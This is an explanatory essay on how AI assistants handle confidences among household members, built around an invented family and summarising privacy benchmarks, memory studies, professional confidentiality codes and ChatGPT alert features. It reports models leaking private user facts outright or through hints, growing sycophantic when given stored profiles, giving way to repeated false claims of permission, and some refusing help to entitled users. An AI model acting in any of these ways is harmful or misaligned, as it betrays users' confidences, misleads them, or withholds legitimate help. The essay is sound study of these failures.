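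Information has leaked if it went somewhere it shouldn't have. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity offers a way to decide whether it did. The theory treats information as private when it flows only in ways allowed by the norms of the setting where it was shared. It describes a flow by who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and on what terms the sender shared it.

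Under the theory, whether a fact may be shared depends on who receives it and on what terms, not on whether the fact is secret or public. Ana can tell her neurologist about her tablets because medical norms allow it and the neurologist needs to know. If the neurologist's receptionist told Ben about them, that would break those norms. When Ana mentions the tablets in a private chat with the AI, she does so to get advice about side effects. If the AI then mentions them when Ben asks about painkillers, the information has reached a new recipient on terms she never accepted.

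It isn't a leak if Ana tells Ben herself or asks the AI to draft a message explaining it to him. But a disclosure can be a leak even if it harms no one. Ben might be very glad to have found out before the next school run, and passing the information to him would still have broken the terms on which Ana shared it.

Household norms are harder to determine than a clinic's. Ana may think her treatment is her own business, while Ben may think partners should tell each other about anything that affects their child's safety. Contextual integrity identifies the disagreement but doesn't settle it. Whether an AI should keep such a secret is a separate question.

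### When an assistant writes to someone else

People increasingly let an AI assistant answer messages and make arrangements for them. Ana's secret could then reach Ben without anyone opening her account, because her assistant might use what it has stored about her when it replies to him. Three benchmarks test for this kind of leak, all using invented people and mostly in settings outside the home.

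One is CIMemories, by Mireshghallah and colleagues. It gives a model stored facts about a person, then has it write on that person's behalf in different settings, such as a loan application. It tests whether the model shares the facts that suit the setting and withholds the others, counting only facts that the model states outright.

In *MuPPET*, Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026) tested how a model replies when several people will read the answer. They generated 562 workplace group chats, drawn from teams of 20. The model acted as one employee's assistant and had notes from that person's earlier conversations, which mixed private facts with practical needs. Each chat ended with a colleague asking the assistant a work question. A good answer might say that the employee can't take on extra shifts without mentioning the illness behind it.

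To measure the effect of the audience, the researchers repeated the test with the same material but told the model that only the person asking would see the reply. In both versions, they also told it that the employee was uncomfortable sharing the sensitive information. Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked it in 10% of the one-to-one replies and 23% of the group replies. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 14% and 27%. The other five models, all smaller, leaked more often than these two in both versions. Six of the seven leaked more often in the group version.

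In the main test, which left out that warning, GPT-5.5 leaked in 49% of the group chats and Gemini in 39%. The researchers then tried privacy instructions from CIMemories. The strictest set reduced leaks to about 9% for both models but made the replies less useful. The share of GPT-5.5's replies that used at least one relevant practical detail from the notes fell from 82% to 66%.

To find out why the models leaked private facts, Ruzzetti and colleagues also asked them separate questions about who was in the chat, who already knew the fact, and whether it was appropriate to share. The smallest models often lost track of the people. The two leading models mostly failed to work out what was suitable for the whole group, or answered every question correctly and leaked the fact anyway.

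Colleagues have roles that make some limits fairly obvious, while relatives rely more on unspoken expectations. The researchers note that their benchmark doesn't cover family groups. The benchmark also counts any disclosure as a leak because its invented employees never say what they would be happy to share, though some real employees might not mind.

### Leaks through hints

An assistant can give away a secret without stating it. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of booking a hotel for someone with diabetes. If the assistant asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies, whoever handles the booking can probably guess the condition. Asking only whether the room has a fridge would meet the need and reveal much less.

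The researchers invented ten people, each with 27 ordinary memory notes about hobbies, meals, schedules and the like. They added three records that pointed to one sensitive fact, such as diabetes, pregnancy, a religion or money trouble. The assistant then replied to a routine message, for example about a flight or a group dinner. After excluding implausible combinations, the researchers had 950 cases.

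The researchers had another model play a curious but honest recipient and guess the private fact behind each reply. Because a guess could be right by luck, they subtracted the success rate for replies written without the sensitive records. They generated five replies per case and counted a leak if any of them revealed the fact, so the figures reflect a bad case rather than the leak rate for a single message.

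The table gives the results with an ordinary instruction to personalise the reply, and with an added instruction not to overshare.

| Model | States the fact, ordinary instruction | Recipient's first guess is right, ordinary instruction | States the fact, privacy instruction | Recipient's first guess is right, privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
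| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 23.5% | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 53.7% | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 59.7% | 14.7% | 33.4% |

The privacy instruction nearly eliminated outright disclosure in three models, but the recipient could still guess the fact in 13% to 21% of cases. The replies met the person's practical needs about as often as before. Letting GPT-6.1 Sol reason for longer also reduced outright disclosure much more than it reduced successful guesses.

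Removing the name of the condition from the notes barely helped. With the privacy instruction, the recipient guessed correctly in 20.6% of cases when GPT-6.1 Sol's notes described the medicine and equipment but never named the illness, compared with 21.0% for the original notes. This fell to 14.0% when the notes stated the fact in a single sentence, the form CIMemories uses. Detailed notes may give the assistant more to hint with. If Ana deletes the word "epilepsy" from her memory but leaves the dizziness, the dose and the neurologist's appointments, her assistant may still reveal that she has epilepsy.

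Ben would also be better at guessing than the recipient in this experiment, which had only general knowledge, because he already knows that Ana has epilepsy. If her assistant writes that she would rather not drive "while things settle down", that may be enough for him to guess why.

Ana's case is hardest because a safe reply has to hint at her secret. Huang and colleagues don't count a leak when the task requires the assistant to act on the sensitive notes, but only if the notes state that requirement explicitly. If Ana's notes say that she stopped her tablets, but not that she mustn't drive, then an assistant that took her off the school run could count as leaking her secret if Ben guessed why. It would get a better privacy score by keeping quiet, but Ana would still be driving.

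The researchers suggest that an assistant should explain the risk and get the user's approval before sending a reply like that. Ana could then give Ben the real reason, find another way to stay off the road, or at least know what her message would reveal when she decides whether to send it.

### How a stored complaint shapes later advice

An AI's memory can affect a couple even if nothing one partner says reaches the other. Some AIs, such as Claude, are designed to remember the people in a user's life. Suppose Ana complains to the AI after the forgotten school pickup and again when Ben is late for dinner, but doesn't open the app on the evenings when he is on time. Her account memory might then include a note such as "partner is unreliable and leaves childcare to her".

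When Ana later asks how to split the summer holidays, the software may load that note along with her question. The model then starts with a judgement of Ben that he has never seen and can't answer. The note also leaves out the circumstances in which Ana wrote the complaints, including how angry she was. She may not notice its influence, because this time she typed nothing about Ben's reliability. The software may also be saving notes about her in Ben's account.

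A note like this may not change the advice much. Short remarks of this kind made little difference in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests, but the models there also had a full account of the conflict. A stored note, however, can affect the answers to many later questions, including vague ones that give few other facts.

The best evidence on memory and agreement comes from Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They measured inappropriate agreement, meaning going along with a claim, preference or self-assessment that calls for correction or at least some resistance. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with a particular invented user, and gave them to 14 models with and without information about that user.

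Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the increase didn't come simply from adding a paragraph about a person.

Old conversations had a smaller effect than the profile. When the researchers replaced the profile with 32,000 tokens of chat (very roughly 24,000 words), personal conversations raised inappropriate agreement by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when they came from a different invented user. An equally long conversation about maths, science and coding lowered it by 1.5 points. The profile's influence also weakened when a long conversation separated it from the new message. This is a reason for concern about memory products, which turn long histories into short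 notes and can place those notes close to the new message.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jain and colleagues that also found more agreement when models had user profiles or earlier conversations. Huang and colleagues cite two more benchmarks from 2026, PersistBench and OP-Bench, in which assistants with memory often brought up irrelevant notes and became more sycophantic.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also re-examined the idea that training on human preferences makes models flatter their users. In three preference datasets, the more agreeable reply was preferred more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. Much of that margin came from cases where the user was right. Results differed between datasets for mistaken claims about morals or relationships, which are the closest to a household quarrel. Voters on the public website Chatbot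 Arena favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while in a dataset that sampled people across five countries, the less agreeable reply was preferred slightly more often.

For the memory experiment, the researchers invented the users and wrote messages to suit them, so a matching profile may have had more influence than the patchy notes in a real account would. They call it a stress test and don't claim to show how often memory misleads real people. They also did not test the effect of a stored description of an absent partner. That would require a perspective swap with each side's account memory loaded, and nobody seems to have published one.

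Until someone does, Ana can run a rough version of the test herself by asking the same question once with memory on and again in a chat that doesn't use it, then checking whether the AI's opinion of Ben changes. Starting a new session with memory still on isn't enough, because the second answer may draw on the same notes as the first. Repeating both a few times would help allow for chance. She can also read the notes and correct any she wouldn't be willing to defend in front of Ben.

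## Should the AI keep each person's confidences or help them coordinate?

Ben's rota still has Ana driving their son to school. The company that runs the chatbot already has the information that would change it, because Ana typed it into her own account. By default, the chatbot doesn't use her account's memory in Ben's sessions, but that is a design choice. A company could link the accounts of people who live together and let the AI draw on all of them. It would then need a policy for handling confidences like Ana's.

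### Five policies

The table shows what five possible policies would mean when Ben asks for his rota.

| Policy | What the AI does in Ben's session |
|---|---|
| Complete separation | Writes the rota from what Ben typed and nothing else |
| Sharing by consent | Adds only what Ana has agreed to pass on |
| No secrets | Tells Ben about the tablets, having announced at the start that it would share such things |
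| Silent use | Gives the school runs to someone else, or warns him about Ana driving, without repeating what she wrote |
| Confidentiality with a danger exception | Keeps Ana's other secrets but tells Ben this one, because the boy is at risk |

Complete separation lets Ana ask the AI a question that she wouldn't ask Ben or Carol. If she expected her words to reach Ben, she might never mention the tablets. Ben would then know no more than he does under separation, and Ana would miss the advice to ring her doctor. Separation is also easy to explain, and the company doesn't have to keep a record of who lives with whom. It prevents leaks in a way that a doctor who treats both partners can't, because a session can't reveal a secret it never received.

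If the AI shares information only by consent, Ana decides in her own session what Ben is told. When she asks about the side effects, the AI can tell her not to drive until she has spoken to her doctor, and ask whether anyone relies on her for lifts. If she mentions the school run, it can offer to let Ben know. She might agree to let it tell him that she can't drive this month, without giving the reason. Ben could then plan the rota, though he might guess why. But Ana can also refuse, and she may then keep driving the boy to school without Ben knowing about the risk.

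Under a no-secrets policy, the AI is honest with everyone, provided all three hear about the policy before they type anything. Nobody could use the AI to plan behind another's back, and Ben would know that his rota reflected whatever the others had told the AI. But people would adapt to the policy. Ana could take her question to a different chatbot, and the AI would lose the facts that the policy was meant to pool.

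Silent use seems to avoid this conflict. Ben gets a safer rota, the AI never repeats what Ana wrote, and she doesn't have to have the conversation she has been putting off. If it worked, it would probably be the best of the five.

The argument for a danger exception starts with the boy, who has no account and no say. Ana is entitled to risk her own health, but he hasn't agreed to share that risk, and a one-sentence warning to Ben could prevent a crash. But for the exception to work, the company would have to decide what counts as serious danger, and the AI would have to recognise it from a few lines of text.

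### Why silent use gives the secret away

Suppose Ben knows that the AI draws on Ana's sessions as well as his own. Before he asks for the rota, he thinks it 10% likely that she has stopped her medication. The AI warns him about her driving with probability 0.9 if she has stopped and 0.2 if she hasn't, since it sometimes raises the subject with people whose partners have epilepsy anyway. (All these numbers are invented.)

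In a hypothetical group of 100 couples in this position, 10 have a partner who has stopped taking her tablets, and the AI gives a warning in 9 of those cases. In the other 90, she is still taking them, and the AI gives a warning in 18. Only 9 of the 27 warnings concern a partner who has stopped, so a warning raises Ben's estimate that his partner has stopped from 10% to 33%, although the AI never mentioned the tablets.

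He also learns something if the AI doesn't warn him. It gives no warning in 73 of the 100 couples, and the partner has stopped in only one of those, so his estimate would fall to about 1.4%.

The AI could hide the secret better by giving more warnings to people who don't need them. In the table, the chance of a warning stays at 0.9 when Ana has stopped and varies when she hasn't.

| Chance of a warning if she hasn't stopped | Ben's estimate after a warning | Ben's estimate after no warning |
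|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 67% | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 1.4% |
| 0.6 | 14% | 2.7% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 10% |

The better the AI targets its warnings, the more each one reveals. If *a* is the chance of a warning when Ana has stopped and *b* the chance when she hasn't, Ben's estimate of the probability that she has stopped, after he gets a warning, is 0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9*b*). This equals his original 10% only when *a* and *b* are the same. The AI also has to word Ben's warning as it would for other people, because a more urgent one would give him a clue.

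Advice that meets this condition is general safety advice. The AI could tell every partner who mentions epilepsy and driving that missed or stopped medication makes seizures more likely, and suggest that the couple check together whether the one with epilepsy is fit to drive. That would reveal nothing about Ana, but the AI could give the same advice under complete separation, because it relies only on what Ben typed. Silent use can therefore add to Ben's advice only by revealing some of Ana's secret.

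If Ben doesn't know that the AI has access to Ana's sessions, he might well take the warning for routine caution and miss the clue. But keeping him unaware would require the company to hide from its customers how it uses what they write, which would work only until people found out. Ana wouldn't have agreed to the arrangement either.

Most people who receive general advice don't need it, and some will learn to skip it. But Ben would lose little by following it, because asking Ana takes a minute. She might not tell him the truth, but the advice would give him a reason to ask, which his original conversation didn't.

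### What separation costs

Suppose that while Ana is away, the school leaves a message for both Ben and Carol saying the boy is ill. Exactly one of them should collect him. If both go, one has left work unnecessarily, and if neither goes, he has to wait. Ben and Carol can't reach each other, so each asks the AI what to do.

If the two sessions treat Ben and Carol alike and have no shared signal, each person gets the same advice and goes with the same probability, *p*. The chance that Ben goes and Carol stays is *p*(1 − *p*), and the reverse is equally likely, so the chance that exactly one goes is 2*p*(1 − *p*). This chance is highest, at one half, when *p* is one half. In that case there is also a one in four chance that both go and a one in four chance that neither does.

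Firmer advice doesn't help. If the AI tells both of them to go and both obey, the plan always fails. Suppose it aims for each to go with probability *p* = 0.8, because a wasted trip is better than a stranded child. The child is then stranded in only 4% of cases, but both people come in 64%, and the plan works in the remaining 32%.

A shared signal solves the problem. The AI could toss one virtual coin for the two sessions, sending Ben if it lands heads and Carol if it lands tails. Exactly one of them goes every time, and neither has a reason to ignore the advice. When the AI tells Ben to go, he knows that it has told Carol to stay, so the boy will be left waiting if he doesn't go. The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced this idea, now called a correlated equilibrium, in 1974. The coin reveals nothing about either person, but the sessions need a link to share the result.

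A rule based on roles works equally well without a link between the sessions. The AI could follow the convention that a parent collects the child and a grandparent steps in only when the parent asks. It would then tell Ben to go and Carol to wait for his call. In each session, the AI needs to know only how its user is related to the boy and that a parent has received the message. Because Ben and Carol use the same model, both sessions are likely to apply the same convention.

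The rule fails if Ben is stuck on a train, and the AI's random variation could sometimes make it fail too. A better rule therefore ends with "if you can't go, ring Carol". In most families the two would ring each other first, and the 50% limit would never apply. Separation therefore does little harm when people only need to agree on who does what.

Keeping a confidence does far more harm when it leaves one person without a fact. Ben couldn't learn from any convention about roles that Ana isn't safe to drive, and a rule that mothers do the morning run would have her driving every day.

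### What therapists, lawyers, mediators and doctors do

Several professions advise people who live together and hear things from one that matter to another. Their codes don't agree on a single policy.

The code of the American Association for Marriage and Family Therapy follows the policy of sharing by consent. It forbids a therapist who sees a couple to reveal one partner's confidences to the other without the confiding partner's written permission. Many couple therapists instead ask both partners to accept a no-secrets agreement before treatment begins, so that the therapist won't have to hide an affair that one of them admits to on the phone. The profession uses two of the five policies, depending on what the couple agreed to at the outset.

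Lawyers have written more about the problem. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules on which most US states base their own. Under the ABA's *Rule 1.7*, a lawyer has a conflict of interest if one client's interests directly oppose another's, or if duties to one person are likely to limit seriously what the lawyer can do for another. The lawyer may still act for both, but only if four conditions hold:

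- The lawyer reasonably believes that both will get competent and diligent help.
- The law doesn't prohibit it.
- Neither client is making a claim against the other in the same proceedings.
- Each gives informed consent, confirmed in writing.

Agreeing to share a lawyer doesn't settle what the lawyer should do with one client's secret. In *A. v. B. v. Hill Wallack* (1999), a unanimous New Jersey Supreme Court considered the case of a married couple who had hired a law firm to draw up their wills. Each left their property to the other, so if the wife died first, her property would go to her husband and might later pass to his children.

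While the firm was preparing the wills, another woman hired it to bring a paternity claim against the husband. The firm searched its files for conflicts and found none, because a clerk had misspelled the couple's surname. The husband received a letter from the firm's family lawyers and didn't point out that he was already a client. A DNA test showed that the child was his. His wife signed her will without knowing that the child existed.

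The firm discovered the overlap when it asked for details of the husband's assets and his new lawyers replied that the firm already had them. It dropped the paternity case, then told the husband that it would tell his wife that the child existed, but not who the child was, unless he told her first. He asked the courts to stop the firm from telling her.

The Supreme Court ruled that the firm could tell her. New Jersey's rules let a lawyer reveal a confidence to correct a fraud in which the client has used the lawyer's services, and the Court treated hiding the child while planning the wills as a fraud on the wife. It gave two further reasons: the firm had learned about the child from the mother, not from the husband in confidence, and both spouses had signed letters acknowledging that information from one could become available to the other.

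Those two reasons would favour Ana. She told the AI about the tablets herself, in a private session, and she never signed anything about sharing. But her secret endangers a child's life, while the Court was dealing with an inheritance. A separate New Jersey rule compels lawyers to disclose, but the Court thought the wife's property was too unlikely to reach the child in that case for the rule to apply. It didn't decide whether the firm had any other duty to tell the wife.

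Ethics committees in New York and Florida decided differently. Pollock discusses a New York opinion about two business partners who shared a lawyer. One partner said he was speaking in confidence, then admitted he was breaking their agreement. The committee said the lawyer had to keep quiet, partly because nobody had warned the partners that secrets would be shared. Florida's committee reached the same result for a husband who had secretly left a substantial part of his estate to a woman he was having an affair with. It reasoned that people who share a lawyer don't necessarily expect the lawyer to pass on everything. Neither state had New Jersey's exception for fraud.

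The *Restatement of the Law Governing Lawyers*, an influential summary of US law, took a middle position in the draft that the Court used. If the clients have an agreement about secrets, the lawyer follows it. Otherwise, the lawyer may tell the affected client if the risk is immediate and large enough to outweigh the other's interest in secrecy. The draft gives two versions of an example in which a husband asks the couple's lawyer to set up a trust for a secret child. If the money would otherwise have gone to his favourite charity, the wife loses nothing and the lawyer may stay silent. If it would come out of her share, the lawyer may tell her, and must stop acting for both spouses if she isn't told.

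Under this test, Ben has a claim to know about Ana's tablets because he is planning school runs around her, so the fact bears directly on his decision. Carol wants her daughter to move home and has much less claim to know, however worried she is.

The draft also allows the lawyer to tell the wife only that he is withdrawing because her husband won't let him disclose something. That keeps the details private, but she would start asking questions. An AI that refused to write Ben's rota because of what Ana had told it would give Ana away for the same reason a targeted warning does.

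Mediators often meet each side alone, so they are the closest match for an AI that household members consult separately. *The Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), by the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution, forbid a mediator to convey what someone said in a private session "directly or indirectly" without that person's consent. If the AI warned Ben only because of something Ana had said, it would be conveying that indirectly, so the standard seems to rule out even silent use of what she said.

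The *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025) from the Association of Family and Conciliation Courts (AFCC) require the mediator to explain the confidentiality of separate sessions before holding any. The mediator should give examples of exceptions to confidentiality, such as child maltreatment or threats of suicide or violence. If a party withholds information that the other needs for an informed decision, the mediator may have to suspend or end the mediation. AFCC adds that ending it should not put anyone at greater risk, but doesn't explain how to stop the other party from drawing conclusions when it ends.

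A mediator who keeps a secret still isn't entitled to mislead anyone. In October 2025 the ABA issued its first opinion on how its conduct rules apply directly to lawyers who mediate. *Truth, Confidentiality and the Case for Mediation*, from the dispute resolution company JAMS, says the opinion holds lawyer-mediators to a higher standard of truthfulness than lawyers who negotiate for a client. The New York State Bar Association's *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518* attributes the difference to the mediator's role and how people rely on it. By that standard, an AI that knew about the tablets could decline to discuss Ana's health with Ben, but it couldn't assure him that she was fine to drive.

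A doctor in the United States may tell a relative who is involved in a patient's care what that relative needs to know, if the patient agrees or doesn't object when given the chance. HIPAA, the federal privacy rule, also lets a doctor warn someone who can help prevent a serious and imminent threat, without the patient's consent, if the doctor believes in good faith that the warning is necessary. A danger on the next morning's school run might qualify, although some states have stricter laws.

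By contrast, guidance from the General Medical Council tells British doctors to try to persuade an unfit patient to stop driving. If the patient carries on and puts others at risk of death or serious harm, the doctor should contact the licensing agency. The doctor may discuss the matter with relatives if the patient agrees. So even a profession that breaks a confidence to protect other road users doesn't necessarily inform the patient's partner.

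### Where the comparison breaks down

All these professionals know whom they are advising. A couple hires a lawyer or therapist together and can agree to rules about secrets at the first meeting. *Split Decisions*, an article in the *ABA Journal*, says the best time to deal with a possible conflict between keeping one client's confidences and informing the other is at the start of the joint work. Ana, Ben and Carol had no such meeting. They each opened an account with a company, at different times and for different purposes, and none of them agreed to be a joint client.

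The AI also usually doesn't know that its users are related. According to the comments on conflicts of interest in the Missouri Supreme Court's *Supreme Court Rules*, a law firm must have procedures for detecting such connections, and a firm without them can't use ignorance as an excuse. The New Jersey firm had a procedure, but it missed the connection because a name was misspelled. A chatbot company would find connections harder to detect, because it has millions of customers who describe each other as "my partner" or "Mum".

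A company could try to identify households from addresses, payment cards or shared devices. It would sometimes link flatmates, or former partners who never updated their details, and it could endanger someone who had left an abusive partner. It would also collect sensitive information about people's relationships, even if no secret ever needed to pass between them. Any link is safer if the people concerned create it themselves.

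Professionals can also investigate before they act. Pollock cites advice from the American College of Trust and Estate Counsel that a lawyer should first urge the client to tell the other spouse and explain the legal consequences of staying silent. The lawyer then considers what both clients expected and what harm could follow from speaking or not speaking. Ana's AI can urge her to tell Ben, but only while she is using it. Once she closes the app, it can't check whether she has restarted the tablets, rung her neurologist or stopped driving. It also can't be sure that she was writing about herself.

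Two practices do carry over from the codes, because neither requires the judgement of a trained professional who knows the family. The AI can explain its rules on secrets before anyone confides in it, and it can ask the person with the secret to disclose it themselves before considering any other step.

### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

Some products already make limited exceptions to confidentiality when someone may be in danger. ChatGPT can alert a parent about a teenager, and can alert one chosen person about an adult.

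The parent's alerts work only if parent and teenager have linked their accounts, which either of them can propose and the other must accept. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists three grounds for an alert:

- Trained reviewers identify a serious concern about self-harm.
- Trained reviewers identify behaviour that may be associated with disordered eating and could signal a health concern.
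- OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over conversations relating to acts of violence.

The alerts are on by default once the accounts are linked. They briefly describe the type of concern and may suggest sources of help. They don't include any of the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff can't provide a transcript. The teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, which stops the alerts, but ChatGPT then notifies the parent. The link ends when ChatGPT identifies the teenager as 18 or older.

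OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (7 May 2026) announced an optional feature for adults. The user names one other adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact, encourages the user to contact that person directly, and suggests how to start the conversation. A small team of trained people then reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they share the concern, the contact gets a short message that gives the general reason and asks them to check in, but includes no details of the chat.

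The feature covers personal accounts in most countries, but not business or education accounts. The help page *Being someone's trusted contact* describes the trigger more narrowly, as possible talk of suicide, and tells contacts that they are not solely responsible for the person's safety. Users can remove their contact in the settings. A contact who wants to stop after accepting must ask OpenAI's support team, which may take up to a week to act, according to *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*.

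Neither kind of alert would reach Ben. Ana is an adult, so the parental controls don't apply to her, and she may never have named a trusted contact. Even if she had named Ben, the trusted-contact feature wouldn't alert him, because she hasn't talked about harming herself. It is meant to protect the user, but the person most in need of protection here is a child who rides in the back seat.

False alarms are an obvious objection to extending such alerts. eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens* quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that it "might sometimes raise an alarm when there isn't real danger". The rarer the danger, the larger the share of alerts that are false. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 users are in serious danger, and that an automated system flags 90 of them along with 1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,089 people, of whom only about 8% would be in danger. Human reviewers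 can remove many of the mistakes, but they are strangers who must read some very private conversations to do so.

A mistaken self-harm alert usually leads to an awkward phone call from someone the user chose. A mistaken message to Ben about Ana's medication could start a lasting quarrel, or give Carol an argument for bringing her daughter home. A brief alert also leaves the recipient to guess the details. A parent told only that reviewers have a concern about disordered eating may respond as though the teenager had written something much worse or much milder.

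Another objection is that people who expect an alert will say less. A teenager who wants to avoid one can unlink the accounts, though this triggers a notification, or use a different chatbot that isn't linked. The people with most reason to hide a danger may therefore be the first to stop talking about it, and the AI would lose its chance to persuade them to get help. This counts strongly against a broad exception to confidentiality, but it doesn't rule out one for when death is a real and immediate possibility. Telling users about the exception in advance makes it fairer, but also lets them know what to leave out.

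If the AI made an exception to Ana's confidentiality because of the danger, it would at least need to start in her own session. It would tell her plainly that she could have a seizure while driving with her son in the car, and ask her to arrange another driver. It would consider contacting someone else only if she refused. OpenAI follows a similar order for trusted contacts, first telling the user that it may notify their contact.

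### Asking before sharing

Some evidence suggests that people want to decide for themselves what an AI passes on, but it comes from caregivers considering what to share with clinicians, not relatives considering what to share with each other. For *CAREMIRROR* (2026), Shi, Nguyen and colleagues interviewed 14 people in the United States who had cared for someone with dementia, 11 as family members and 3 as professionals. The participants tried a prototype app that tracks a caregiver's own wellbeing through mood check-ins, questionnaires and a chatbot. The researchers then described a connected dashboard for clinicians and asked what should appear on it.

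Participants saw value in a clinician knowing how they were coping, especially if it led to help. But several wanted the app to ask permission before it sent anything. P13, a professional caregiver, said that if the app reported to his doctor automatically, "I might be less willing to have an honest conversation with it". He also worried that an AI summary could put a mistake into his medical records. P8 preferred to set the rules once, with a list of what the app could and couldn't share.

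Shi and colleagues conclude that sharing should be a continuing negotiation. A caregiver might share a trend or a short summary while keeping the conversations private, and change the arrangement later. They also recommend that caregivers be able to inspect and correct what the AI has written about them before anyone else reads it.

These were reactions to a prototype in interviews of about an hour, so they don't show what people would do after months of use. The remark about honesty comes from one man. Sharing with a partner also differs from sharing with a doctor, who has professional duties and doesn't live with the patient. Ana might find it harder to refuse Ben than to refuse a clinician, especially if he could see that she had turned sharing off.

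When the AI asks for permission also matters. If Ben asked for a rota and the AI replied that it was waiting for Ana's permission to tell him something, he would know that she was keeping something from him. The AI would have to ask Ana in her own session, whether or not Ben had raised the subject, and give him no sign if she refused.

P8's list of rules and P13's request to be asked each time would also lead to different results for Ana. When she first set up a linked account, she would quite likely have ticked a box to keep her health private, and Ben would hear nothing. If the AI asked her again after explaining the danger, she might send him a message saying only "I can't drive for a few weeks. Can you or Mum do the school run?" She could already do that without linked accounts, by copying the words from an ordinary private session into a text.

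## Would one shared assistant work better?

Linking their accounts would still leave Ana, Ben and Carol in three private sessions. A company could instead give the family one assistant set up to work for all of them. If Ben requested a rota, the assistant would message Ana to find out which mornings she can drive and Carol to find out when she is free, then send everyone the same plan. Chung and colleagues proposed something similar for the boy with kidney disease. All three adults would then be principals, and the assistant would need a way to decide what to do when they want different things.

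### Adding up what three people want

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, express this choice as a formula. For each possible action *a*, person *i* has a utility *U*ᵢ(*a*), a number for how good the action is for that person. Each person also has a weight *w*ᵢ, a number for how much that person counts. The assistant should pick the action that gives the highest value of

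*w*₁*U*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*a*)

among the actions that the rules allow. Authority rules decide whose instruction wins when two conflict, and access rules decide who may learn what. An action that breaks a rule is ruled out, however high its score.

In the table, Ana, Ben and Carol rate three plans from 0 to 10. The ratings are invented.

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Carol | Total, equal weights | Total, Ana counts triple | Total, Carol counts triple |
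|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 8 | 6 | 1 | 15 | 31 | 17 |
| Ana moves in with Carol | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 | 14 | 30 |
| Carol comes over for the school run | 6 | 7 | 5 | 18 | 30 | 28 |

With equal weights, Carol comes over. If either woman counts triple, she gets her own first choice, so whoever sets the weights largely decides the outcome.

A company can use its organisation chart to decide how much weight each person's preferences get, but a family has no equivalent. Equal weights would be unfair on some questions, since Carol would have as much say as Ana over where Ana should live. Letting the person who pays for the subscription choose would be worse. The weights should probably depend on the question, with Ana's preferences counting most for her own treatment and Carol's for her own mornings. The boy has no account, so his preferences count for nothing unless somebody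 thinks to include him. Yang and colleagues take the weights as given and leave the harder problem of combining people's preferences to future work.

Rules may suit families better than weights. A rule such as "Nobody moves house without agreeing to it" removes Carol's favourite plan however people rate it. But the access rules create another problem. Ben gives "nothing changes" a 6 because he thinks Ana is safe to drive. He might give it a 0 if he knew about the tablets, but the assistant can't tell him. If it quietly corrects his rating, it is again using Ana's secret without repeating it, which would give her away.

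People can also exaggerate. If Ana rates her mother's visits 2 instead of 6, the visits' total drops to 14 and "nothing changes" wins with 15. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), by Fickinger and colleagues, points out that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply to an AI that serves several people, because each may mislead it about what they want. The paper also explores a partial remedy, learning from what people do when a false choice would leave them worse off. Ana loses nothing by typing a low number, but she would lose some sleep if she turned down her mother's help for a week.

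### One assistant, many colleagues

To see how well current models cope with several principals, Yang and colleagues built a set of tests called Muses-Bench and ran it on 26 models. Simulated employees, from interns to chief executives, all used one assistant. The researchers put each person's name beside their message. There were three tasks:

- **Conflicting instructions.** A chief executive wants work on a new model to stop, and an engineer wants it to continue. The assistant has to work out whose instructions to follow, then carry them out exactly.
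- **Protected information.** The assistant guards something like a salary database, which only certain people may see. Others try to get at it over ten rounds, sometimes by pretending to have permission.
- **Scheduling.** The assistant has to find a meeting time that suits everyone who must attend, and ask anyone whose availability it doesn't know.

The table shows scores out of 100 for some recent models. "Privacy" measures how well the model kept protected information from people who weren't allowed to see it, and "usefulness" measures how well it served people who were allowed to see it.

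| Model | Privacy | Usefulness | Successful scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97.6 | 74.8 | 73.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94.9 | 78.2 | 67.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol leaked almost nothing, but it often failed to help people who were entitled to an answer. Claude Sonnet 5 helped them more but also leaked more. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, helped more than Claude and leaked less, so a model can be helpful without giving up much privacy. GLM-5.3 also had the best scheduling result of all 26 models, though it still failed one time in five.

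Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 for privacy in the first round and 91.1 by the tenth. The decline is worrying for a family, whose members would keep asking for years. Ben might well type something like "Ana said you could tell me" without thinking of himself as an attacker.

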